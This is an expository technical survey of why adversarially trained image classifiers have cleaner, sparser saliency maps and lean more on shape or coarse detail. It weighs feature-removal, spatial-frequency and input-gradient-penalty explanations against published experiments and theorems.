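Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this distinction into definitions that apply to any pictures. A feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

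$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho>0$$

It is a robust feature if it still agrees after the worst permitted alteration:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test. In the invented task, the strong cue scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.3 under attack, so it is robust. The average of the weak cues is slightly more useful, at 0.95, but scores −0.95 under attack, so it is non-robust.

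To find out whether photographs contain both kinds, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set so that only the features a robust network uses would predict the label. For each training picture, they took another at random and changed it in 1,000 small steps, until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to the original. They gave the altered picture the original's label. Anything the robust network did not use came from the random picture, and so had no connection with the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network. They then trained new networks on each set without attacks.

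| Training | Unaltered | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, pictures rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, pictures rebuilt from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the pictures rebuilt from the robust network gave a fairly robust network, and lengthening the attacks to as many as 2,500 steps lowered its accuracy by at most two percentage points. Training on the control set gave almost no robustness, so the rebuilding procedure alone cannot be the cause. Robustness can therefore come from removing features from the data, as the explanation requires. But the new network was far less robust than the adversarially trained one, so the rebuilt pictures do not capture everything that made the original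 robust.

A second experiment tested whether fragile features are useful by themselves. Ilyas and colleagues altered each picture, by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, until a standard network labelled it as another class. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures, using that class as the correct label. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled. When they chose the new labels at random, the new network labelled 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

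They also moved every label on by one class, so that each picture's visible content consistently pointed to a wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. On a reduced ImageNet with nine broad classes, it got 87.9% right in the earlier experiment and 64.4% with the shifted labels. The tiny alterations must contain real information about the classes, because the network had no other way to learn the correct ones.

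Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge two complications. Gabriel Goh found that a little information from robust features leaks into the randomly relabelled set. This leakage would hardly explain the 43.7% result, where robust features mostly point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples without using non-robust features, so these features are not the only source of vulnerability.

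The experiments do not settle how texture relates to non-robust features. The changes to the relabelled images are nearly invisible, whereas fur and elephant skin are easy to see. A coarse, high-contrast texture might also survive a small perturbation better than a thin contour would, so "non-robust" cannot simply mean "texture".

### Why removing fragile cues could also clean up the maps

In the invented task, the gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights. Training against the attack changes this list from many small entries to a single large one, which is a simple version of a saliency map becoming sparse.

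Ilyas and colleagues studied a more general case, in which the two classes are normally distributed with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. If the features vary independently, the standard classifier's gradient for each feature is its entry in μ divided by its variance. Suppose feature A has mean 1 and variance 1, and feature B has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The gradient is then 1 for A and 20 for B, although the classes are five times further apart along A.

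Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget leaves the centres as they are, but the classifier behaves as if the spread Σ were larger:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ gets smaller as the budget grows. If λ is 1, the variances become about 2.6 and 1.1, and the gradient is 0.38 for A and 0.18 for B. The gradient now points much closer to the direction from one class to the other, so a map of it would mostly show what visibly separates the classes.

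This gives the removal view its own explanation of clean maps, but only for linear classifiers. A linear classifier's gradient is the same at every point, so it cannot have the rapid fluctuations that Smilkov and colleagues blamed for speckle.

### Fine detail and coarse detail

The usual way to connect fragile cues with texture is through spatial frequency. The Fourier transform splits a picture into wave patterns, from broad ones that change slowly across the picture to fine ones that alternate every pixel or two. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of its cycles that fit across the picture. Moderate blurring removes the fine, high-frequency patterns, and with them the hairs in a cat's coat, but leaves the cat's outline recognisable.

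Shape corresponds only approximately to low frequencies and texture to high ones, because a sharp edge also needs high frequencies and broad stripes are a texture made of low ones. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) still lists as an open question which frequencies make up which level of texture.

Fine detail should be fragile because photographs differ from one another mostly in their low frequencies, as Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*. A small adversarial perturbation can therefore overwhelm the fine differences between pictures but barely change the coarse ones. A network that depends on coarse detail should be harder to attack.

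Zhang and Zhu tested this on Caltech-256 by filtering the test pictures in three ways. One filter kept only low frequencies, another kept only high frequencies, and the third removed frequency components at random. They scored the networks as in their other tests.

| Filtered pictures | Standard | Underfitted | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies only | 15.8% | 14.5% | 71.1% |
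| High frequencies only | 16.5% | 17.6% | 3.6% |
| Random deletion | 73.5% | 62.2% | 73.4% |

These are the largest differences in any of Zhang and Zhu's tests. The underfitted network behaves like the standard one on the low and high frequencies, so lower accuracy does not explain the result. The adversarially trained network does no better than the standard one under random deletion, so it isn't just more tolerant of missing information. The sizes of the differences depend on the filters' cutoff between low and high frequencies, which Zhang and Zhu do not specify.

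They took the result on low-pass filtered pictures as support for their view that adversarially trained networks rely on shape, since outlines are mostly coarse. But their networks did poorly on stylised pictures, which also preserve the large-scale layout. A low-pass filter keeps broad areas of colour and shading, whereas stylising changes them. Perhaps these networks depend on coarse appearance in general, with shape as only one part of it.

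Li and colleagues found the same tendency in networks that other teams had trained. They compared six standard CIFAR-10 networks with seven trained to resist attacks, along with others designed to handle noise and blur. For each network, they found the smallest alterations that would change its classifications and measured the frequencies of those alterations, which should be concentrated at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive. The alterations were mostly high-frequency for the standard networks and shifted towards lower frequencies for every robust network.

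Another test combined the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of a picture from a different class, and gradually moved the cutoff between them. The robust networks switched to the class of the low-frequency picture earlier, when it contributed a smaller range of frequencies.

The frequency account also explains why Chen and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 failed in fog and at low contrast, which was hard to reconcile with the shape view. Li and colleagues class fog and contrast changes as low-frequency corruptions. These corruptions disturb the information that a robust network depends on. Frosted-glass blur and coarse pixels mainly damage finer detail, and the same network improved on both.

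### What changes inside the network

If adversarial training removes fine detail, the network's weights should show signs of it. The networks Chen and colleagues studied are all convolutional, meaning their layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture or the previous layer's output. A filter averages out pixel-sized noise if its neighbouring weights are similar, and responds to that noise if they differ sharply.

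Chen and colleagues matched each first-layer filter in the standard AlexNet with the most similar one in the robust AlexNet. The robust filters were much smoother, and their edge detectors were often black and white where the standard ones were colourful. When the researchers added random noise to the pictures, the standard network's first layer passed much of it on, while the robust network's first layer filtered most of it out, although the network had never trained on such noise.

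They also measured roughness across the convolutional layers as total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights.

| Mean total variation | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.20 | 63.59 |
| GoogLeNet | 36.53 | 22.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.35 | 19.96 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that robust networks have much smoother filters on average, but their measure of filter roughness rises by about 9% for ResNet-50. Its first-layer filters looked smoother to them, so the rise may come from later layers. ResNet-50 still had the clearest gains of the three designs on texture-free pictures, and a general smoothing of its filters cannot explain those gains.

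The researchers used Network Dissection to find out what individual units respond to. This method compares the areas where a unit is active with areas that people have labelled with one of about 1,400 concepts. After adversarial training, GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. AlexNet lost 30 dog detectors and 13 cat detectors, and gained 40 sky detectors. If adversarial training taught a network about shape, one might expect more detectors for objects and their parts, not fewer.

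A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a network that also has a high shape bias, also had fewer object and part detectors. After further training on ordinary ImageNet, the number of these detectors rose again and the network's texture bias returned. A network can evidently classify by shape without many units that detect whole objects.

The extra texture detectors are harder to reconcile with the idea that adversarial training removes texture, but the patterns that most strongly activated the "striped" units may help explain them. In the robust AlexNet, these patterns were plain edges, bars and grids, while in the standard network they also included curly patterns and dogs' faces. Since bold stripes can survive a small alteration, this difference suggests that the training discards fine or complicated patterns, some of which are textures, and keeps simple ones, which can form part of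 an outline as well as a surface.

Chen and colleagues tested this double role by switching off one unit at a time and counting how many cue-conflict answers changed. In the standard AlexNet, switching off a texture detector changed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In the robust AlexNet, it changed about as many texture answers as shape answers. The detector labels can be misleading, though. For example, switching off a spiral detector in the standard AlexNet changed 22 texture answers and 18 shape answers, including clocks and cars with round wheels.

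The robust AlexNet gives nearly twice as many shape answers as texture answers to begin with, so losing equal numbers of each means losing a larger share of the texture answers. The even split in raw counts therefore does not mean that the network's units matter equally to both kinds of decision.

### Objections to the frequency account

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues measured which frequencies matter for recognition by adding noise instead of removing detail. They showed greyscale, low-contrast ImageNet pictures to 14 people and 76 networks, with noise in one of seven frequency bands, and found how much noise in each band reduced accuracy to 50%. Accuracy should fall to that level with less noise in the bands a person or network depends on more.

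People were sensitive to a band of frequencies only one octave (a doubling of frequency) wide, from around 28 to 56 cycles per picture. The networks' bands were between 2.30 and 5.98 octaves wide. The widest, about a 63-fold range of frequencies, belonged to an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Among ResNet-50s trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 5, the more robust ones generally had wider bands.

Adversarial training widens the band, whereas one would expect the band to narrow or move downwards if the training only removed fine detail. Across all 76 networks, a narrower band went with a higher shape bias, and bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the differences in shape bias. But adversarial training raises shape bias while widening the band, so bandwidth cannot be what drives shape bias in adversarially trained networks.

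Subramanian and colleagues think their results broadly agree with those of Li and colleagues, because the networks' bands are centred on low frequencies and adversarial training extends them. They also note that adding noise and removing frequencies give different results even in people. Noise in a band may impair a network's performance even if the network can classify images without the information there.

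The test pictures may also account for part of the widening. Subramanian and colleagues reduced them to 20% of their original contrast, and robust networks perform very badly at low contrast. If a network is already doing poorly, less noise in any band will bring it down to 50%, which could make its band look wider than it is.

Another objection is that a preference for coarse detail does little to make a network robust. This preference is easy to produce without adversarial training. In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, a network trained on a mixture of filtered and ordinary pictures outperformed people by about 10% on the most heavily blurred ones. If the fragile cues were simply the fine ones, training a network to prefer coarse detail should make it much more robust.

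Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested this directly. They began with networks trained to make their internal responses resemble activity in the human visual cortex, which makes them somewhat more robust. Among these networks, robustness correlated with reliance on spatial frequencies below 3.5 cycles per picture (0.87) and even more strongly with reliance on the band that people use (0.98).

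Shao and colleagues then trained other networks to favour particular frequency bands by scrambling everything outside the band in 30% or 50% of the training pictures. Favouring low frequencies made the networks only modestly more robust, although it changed their use of frequencies far more than the brain-based training had. Favouring the human band, either alone or together with low frequencies, made them less robust than ordinary training did. The researchers concluded that the shift in frequencies is probably a by-product of whatever makes the brain-aligned networks robust, and not the main cause.

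Li and colleagues did find that blurring is an effective defence, but their blur was a fixed first step in the network, so it also weakened any fine alterations an attacker made. Shao and colleagues changed only the training pictures, so their networks could still use fine detail when tested, and be fooled by it.

Neither of Shao and colleagues' experiments involved adversarially trained networks. The removal view holds that the demand for robustness causes the shift to coarse detail. This is compatible with the shift being a by-product, and it does not require coarse detail to cause robustness. Shao and colleagues' results count against treating "fragile" and "fine" as the same thing, because a network steered towards coarse detail evidently still has many cues that an attack can reverse.

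Which frequencies are fragile may also depend on the network's design. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that the middle and high frequencies of an adversarial alteration cause the damage in convolutional networks. In transformers, a newer design that compares patches from across the picture, the low and middle frequencies are particularly effective. A transformer that stops relying on whatever an attack can reverse might therefore lose some coarse cues, possibly including outlines. The main experiments on adversarial training and shape used convolutional networks, so they do not show whether the same training would make a transformer favour shape.

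## The case that clean maps come from a penalty on the input gradient

A network could have clean saliency maps without relying on shape. The maps show the input gradient, and when the allowed perturbations are small, adversarial training is nearly the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the size of that gradient. On this view, the training cleans the maps almost directly, and any shift towards shape is a separate effect. The idea goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples mainly to the linear behaviour of networks.

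### From the worst case to a penalty

If an alteration δ is small, the loss changes approximately in a straight line:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g\cdot\delta,\qquad g=\nabla_x L(x)$$

An attacker controls only the last term. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best attack moves every colour value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. Each value then adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss, and the total is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, which is their ℓ1 norm. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best attack points along the gradient, and the loss rises by ε times the gradient's Euclidean length. Both are cases of one formula:

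$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|g\|_*,\qquad \|g\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} g\cdot\delta$$

‖g‖∗ is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. It measures the most an attack of size 1 can change a weighted sum with weights g. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

The choice of norm determines which gradients incur a small penalty. For example, we can compare two linear classifiers, each with four inputs and an attack budget of 0.1.

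| Weights | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | Shift under ℓ∞ attack | Shift under ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The two classifiers are equally vulnerable to the ℓ2 attack. The ℓ∞ attack does twice as much damage to the one that spreads its weight over all four inputs, so training against this attack favours gradients concentrated on a few pixels. With 150,000 colour values instead of four, the damage can differ by a factor of nearly 400.

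Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues derived this result in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) and tested it on real networks. They trained many small CIFAR-10 networks with a gradient penalty, one-step attacks or seven-step PGD, each at a range of strengths. At matching strengths, the methods gave almost the same accuracy, gradient size and vulnerability. A network's average gradient size nearly determined how vulnerable it was, whichever method they used. However, their test attack changed each colour value by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and a straight-line approximation works best for small changes.

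Penalties on the gradient's ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms worked equally well, which surprised the researchers. The ratio of the average ℓ1 norm to the average ℓ2 norm was the same for every training method. This counts against the idea that ℓ∞ training concentrates the gradient, because concentration should lower the ℓ1 norm relative to the ℓ2 norm. But these are averages over many pictures, and a few pictures with very large gradients could hide a change in the typical map.

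### When a small gradient is not enough

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, worked out what the straight-line approximation leaves out. Let m(x) be the margin, meaning the probability the network gives to the correct class minus the highest probability it gives to any other, and let ω(ε) be the largest error that the approximation can make within the budget. No attack of size ε can change the label if

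$$m(x)\;\ge\;\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_*+\omega(\varepsilon)$$

A small gradient therefore protects a network only if the margin stays large and the gradient doesn't change much nearby. Training can shrink the gradient without protecting the network by making all the class probabilities more equal, because this shrinks the margin too. The gradient can also be small at a photograph but large a tiny distance away. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail while other attacks succeed, a problem known as gradient masking. To check for this, Finlay and Oberman also attacked their gradient-penalised networks with methods that use no gradients, and found no sign of masking.

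The penalty also becomes a poorer substitute for the attack as the perturbation budget grows. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the search for an attack with a penalty on a small set of sensitive directions. This works for small ℓ2 budgets, but multi-step adversarial training still does substantially better at large ones.

### Clean maps without attacks

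If a gradient penalty is what cleans the maps, then adding one to ordinary training should clean them too. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, did this before the debate about adversarially trained networks began. They minimised

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2\Big]$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and Le Cun had introduced this objective in 1992, under the name "double backpropagation", to help networks generalise.

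Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, house numbers from street photographs, and notMNIST, which contains letters in many typefaces. They compared the penalty with one-step adversarial training and with distillation, an older defence in which a network learns from the output probabilities of an earlier copy. The penalised networks were the most robust to strong attacks designed for other networks, but attacks designed for the penalised networks still succeeded. On the house numbers, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the most robust networks.

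The penalised networks' gradients looked smoother and made more sense as pictures, while those of the adversarially trained networks looked only slightly better than the standard ones. Ross and Doshi-Velez used the one-step method of adversarial training, and the resulting networks had gradients about as large as those of the standard networks. If clean maps come from a smaller gradient, we should expect little improvement here, so this result may not contradict the later reports of clean maps after adversarial training.

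They also ran a study with 11 people. Each person saw 30 pictures that an attack had altered until a network gave a chosen wrong label, and named the two labels that seemed most plausible. In the table, a mistake counts as "reasonable" if the person named the network's wrong label as plausible or could not recognise the picture.

| Network | People fooled: digits | People fooled: house numbers | Mistake reasonable: digits | Mistake reasonable: house numbers |
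|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 46.3% | 41.8% | 81.5% |
| Standard | 2.0% | 40.0% | 26.0% | 63.3% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 1.7% | 23.5% | 25.4% |

To fool a penalised network, an attack more often had to turn the picture into something that people also saw as the other class. The evidence is only suggestive, since the differences in reasonable mistakes between the standard and penalised networks had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, and the study included no adversarially trained network. Tsipras and colleagues later saw the same effect with adversarial training.

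### How close a penalty comes on ImageNet

For years gradient penalties fell well short of adversarial training on large photographs, which suggested that the first-order account missed something important. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) traced much of the shortfall to ReLU, a function used in many networks that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope changes abruptly at zero, so the network's gradient jumps when a ReLU's input crosses zero, and a penalty on that gradient is hard to minimise in small steps.

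A ResNet-50 with ReLU activations, trained with an ℓ1 gradient penalty, labelled 6.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Replacing ReLU with GeLU, a similar function without the kink at zero, raised this to 30.0%. The change made much less difference to adversarial training, which scored 31.6% with ReLU and 32.6% with GeLU.

They then applied the penalty to a Swin Transformer, a stronger design that already uses a smooth function. Training used no attacked pictures and took about 63% of the computation of three-step PGD training. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the logarithms of the saliency map and of the picture's edges, which measures how well the two match.

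| Training | Unaltered | Under AutoAttack | Map's correlation with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | −0.45 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | +0.56 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% | +0.56 |
| Edge matching | 76.8% | 35.0% | +0.61 |

A network trained with the gradient penalty achieves over nine tenths of the robustness of an adversarially trained one. The two networks' saliency maps look alike and follow edges equally well, while the standard network's gradients are largest in flat regions. This is the best evidence that a gradient penalty is enough to produce both robustness and clean maps, at least in a smooth network.

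The last row is from a separate experiment, in which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network so that the direction of its class gradient matched the picture's edges. This objective doesn't limit the gradient's size, yet the network resisted 35% of the attacks. They concluded that image-like gradients are themselves a cause of robustness. Another possible explanation is that matching the edges also made the gradient smaller.

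The adversarially trained network's gradients were still sparser than those of the most robust penalised network, almost entirely because their green-channel values were very small. The first-order formula does not explain this, since under it both kinds of training should penalise the same ℓ1 norm. Penalising the green channel more strongly slightly reduced both accuracy and robustness.

### Choosing the penalty to shape the map

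The duality also works in reverse, so someone who wants maps with a particular structure can choose a penalty that favours it and train against the corresponding attack. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) worked out several such pairs of penalties and attacks in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*.

| Limit on the attack | Penalty on the gradient | Intended map |
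|---|---|---|
| The same limit for each colour value (ℓ∞) | Sum of absolute values (ℓ1) | A few pixels |
| The same ℓ2 limit for each patch | Sum of the patches' ℓ2 norms | A few connected patches |
| No cost up to a threshold, rising cost beyond it | ℓ1 norm plus squared ℓ2 norm | Sparse and more stable |
| Larger changes allowed where people do not look | Squared ℓ2 norm, weighted towards those pixels | Follows human gaze |

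They tested the method with EfficientNet classifiers on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal weight and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of it. The standard network's maps had an average index of 0.465. One-step training against ℓ∞ attacks raised this to 0.567, 0.620 and 0.655 as the budget increased from 0.01 to 0.05 and 0.10. Accuracy was 89.0% for the standard network and 90.5%, 84.1% and 78.9% for the others, in order of increasing budget, so the smallest budget made the maps sparser without reducing accuracy.

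Gong and colleagues also measured how much more class information is lost by removing the highest-ranked pixels than by removing the lowest-ranked ones. This score was 1.81 for the standard network, rose to 2.95 at the smallest budget, and fell to 1.97 at the largest, so the sparsest maps were not the most informative.

In the same experiments, adding the penalty directly to the loss did not produce structured maps. Gong and colleagues thought this was because such an objective is hard to minimise. EfficientNet normally uses a smooth function in place of ReLU, so kinks are an unlikely cause. But Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks failed to train with a strong penalty if the optimiser was unsuitable or the first steps were too large. The failure may therefore be due more to the training procedure than to a flaw in the explanation.

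In an experiment with bird photographs, Gong and colleagues weighted the attack using gaze records from experts, who often looked at the head to identify the species. The overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the network's map and in the gaze map rose from 33.4% to 50.6%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. Attractive or human-like maps can thus result from the chosen penalty, and a network with such maps does not necessarily recognise birds as an expert does.

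### Why a robust gradient might resemble the picture

A gradient can be small and still look like noise, so its size alone cannot explain why a robust network's map resembles the photograph. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proposed a measure of this resemblance, which they called alignment:

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x\cdot\nabla_x S_c(x)|}{\|\nabla_x S_c(x)\|_2}$$

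Here c is the class the network predicts. Alignment is large when the gradient's pattern matches the pattern of pixel values, and dividing by the gradient's length removes the effect of its size.

For a linear classifier with two classes, weights z and no constant term, alignment is exactly the ℓ2 distance from the picture to the nearest point where the label changes. Take a picture with two pixels, x = (3, 4). With weights (1, 0), the distance is 3. With weights (3, 4), which match the picture, it is 25/5 = 5, the largest possible. A classifier that must resist ℓ2 attacks on this picture should therefore have a gradient that resembles the picture.

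The answer changes for an ℓ∞ attack, because the distance is then |x·z| divided by the ℓ1 norm of z. The matching weights give 25/7, or about 3.6, while the weights (0, 1) give 4, so the best gradient for this picture is now nonzero only at the brightest pixel. Whether the most robust gradient resembles the picture or is sparse therefore depends on the attack. A real classifier must handle many pictures with one set of weights, so it cannot have the best gradient for all of them under either attack.

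Deep networks depart from the linear case in two ways. Etmann and colleagues showed that each class score of a ReLU network splits exactly into a linear part and a remainder:

$$S_c(x)=x\cdot\nabla_x S_c(x)+\beta_c(x)$$

The remainder β comes from the biases, the constants that the network adds at each layer. Alignment tracks robustness less well when β is large, or when the gradient of the winning class's score differs much from the gradient of the difference between that score and the nearest competing class's. The second gradient matters for robustness because the label depends only on the difference between scores.

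They tested the connection on 16 handwritten-digit networks and an ImageNet ResNet-50 that they trained further at several penalty strengths. They used the squared gradient penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez, not adversarial training. Median alignment rose steadily with median robustness on ImageNet, but on digits it rose at first and then levelled off.

For individual pictures, the pattern was nearly the opposite. Alignment and robustness were closely correlated in a digit network but not visibly correlated in the ImageNet networks. A clear map of one photograph therefore does not indicate that the network is hard to fool on that photograph, even if networks with clearer maps are harder to fool on average.

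Etmann and colleagues explained both results by how linear the networks were. On ImageNet, as the penalty increased, the typical linear part grew from about 40% of the gap between the two highest scores to almost 100%. The penalty seems to have made these networks more robust and more like the linear model in which robustness and alignment coincide. On digits, the linear part made up most of the gap at first, then fell below half at about the point where alignment levelled off.

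Alignment is a crude measure of what people see in a map. It depends on how the picture is encoded. A black pixel with the value zero adds nothing to the match, even if the network's output depends on that pixel being black. Matching fur also raises alignment as much as matching an outline does.

### Why the maps become sparse

The linear case also shows how sparsity arises during training. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, studied networks with one layer and labels of +1 and −1. They defined the strength a of a feature as the average of the feature times the label, after centring the feature between the two classes. For a feature that is independent of the others within each class, and whose weight has the correct sign, they proved that one average training step under an ℓ∞ attack changes the size of the weight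 by at most

$$\bar g'\,(a-\varepsilon)$$

where ḡ′ is a non-negative number that depends on the loss. If the feature's strength is below the budget, its weight shrinks on average, and it shrinks faster the further below the budget it is.

In the synthetic task of Tsipras and colleagues, the perturbation budget of 0.6 is larger than the strength of each weak cue (0.3) but smaller than that of the strong cue (0.9), so the weak cues' weights shrink towards zero while the strong cue's weight can grow. Here, the gradient penalty and the removal of fragile cues are two descriptions of the same process, and they differ only in deeper networks.

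For one-layer networks, Chalasani and colleagues also derived an exact version of the penalty. Integrated Gradients can divide the change in loss between a picture and an altered copy among the pixels. The worst loss equals the ordinary loss plus the largest ℓ1 norm of these attributions over all permitted alterations. This holds at any budget and requires no linear approximation.

They then measured the sparsity of Integrated Gradients maps in real classifiers and compared adversarial training with an ℓ1 penalty on the network's weights, a standard way to make a model sparse. The table shows each method's increase in the Gini index over ordinary training.

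| Data | Network | Adversarial training | Penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Deep | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Deep | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| Mushroom records | One layer | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spam e-mail | One layer | 0.17 | 0.15 |

In one-layer networks, adversarial training and a penalty on the weights produce about equally clean maps, as one would expect when the weights and the gradient are the same. In deep networks, the weight penalty does little to make the maps cleaner. This supports the idea that adversarial training acts on the input gradient itself and does not merely produce a simpler network. The adversarially trained networks lost between 0.6 and 4.7 percentage points of accuracy.

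### A theorem for two-layer networks

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the argument to networks that are not linear. They considered two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and a network with output f(x). Their starting point is a quantity called nonlocal total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f)=\int\frac{\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}f(x')-f(x)}{\varepsilon}\,d\mu_0(x)+\int\frac{f(x)-\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}f(x')}{\varepsilon}\,d\mu_1(x)$$

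Here μ₀ and μ₁ describe how the pictures of each class are distributed. The first term measures how far an attack can raise the output for pictures of class 0, per unit of budget, and the second how far it can lower the output for class 1. Earlier work had shown that if the loss is |f(x) − y|, adversarial training amounts to minimising the ordinary average loss plus ε times this quantity. As the budget shrinks to zero, the quantity turns into the average dual norm of the gradient:

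$$\mathrm{TV}(f)=\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,d\mu(x)$$

The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, trained on n examples. Their objective adds weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, with strength λ. As n and m grow, the budget ε and the weight decay λ must both go to zero, with their ratio λ/ε settling at a positive number α. They must also shrink slowly enough that

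$$\frac{\log^{3/2}n}{\varepsilon\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon\sqrt m}\;\to\;0$$

One permitted choice is m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3), which gives a budget of 0.1 for 1,000 examples and 0.01 for a million. Under these conditions, a subsequence of the trained networks converges with probability 1 to a solution of

$$\min_f\;\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}\quad\text{among all } f \text{ with the lowest possible average loss}$$

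The Barron semi-norm [f]_B measures the complexity of f by the smallest weights a very wide two-layer network needs to express it. Among equally good classifiers, adversarial training selects one with a small gradient and low complexity. For ℓ∞ attacks, the gradient term is an ℓ1 norm, which favours sparse gradients.

Lunk and colleagues illustrated this with points in a square. In the central region both labels were equally likely, so the boundary's path through it did not affect accuracy. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary. Training against ℓ∞ attacks produced one with long stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient involved only one of the two inputs. Training against ℓ2 attacks produced a smooth but roughly diagonal boundary, so the gradient involved both.

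The theorem's setting still differs considerably from that of the networks whose maps started the debate. The theorem applies to two-layer networks with two classes, as the perturbation budget shrinks to zero, and its objective matches the usual one only for particular losses. It also assumes that images of at least one class can occur anywhere in the space of possible pixel values, but photographs fill only a tiny part of that space.

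As the budget shrinks to zero, the penalty also serves only to break ties between classifiers that minimise the ordinary loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, leaves no ties for it to break under these assumptions, because exactly one score minimises the average loss for each mixture of labels. At the budgets used in practice, which are well above zero, sparse maps more likely result from trading a slightly higher ordinary loss for a smaller gradient.

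### What the measurements show

Lunk and colleagues therefore also measured ordinary deep networks. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ budgets, five times each, and examined ResNet-50s that another team had trained on ImageNet. In both cases, adversarial training lowered the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient and brought more of its entries close to zero. Even budgets too small to noticeably reduce accuracy had this effect.

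Counting near-zero entries can mislead, because shrinking the whole gradient pushes more entries below any fixed threshold without changing the map's pattern. The researchers therefore also used Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall size. For a gradient g with d entries it is

$$\frac{\sqrt d-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}$$

Hoyer sparsity is 1 for the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and 0 for (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). It rose with the ℓ∞ budget on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the maps became more concentrated. Calling them "sparse" is a slight overstatement, since very few entries were exactly zero.

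In a test closer to the theorem, they trained two-layer networks to tell frogs from ships. Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training, and 0.22 with the theorem's total-variation objective. That objective thus behaves much like the usual adversarial one, at least in this small case.

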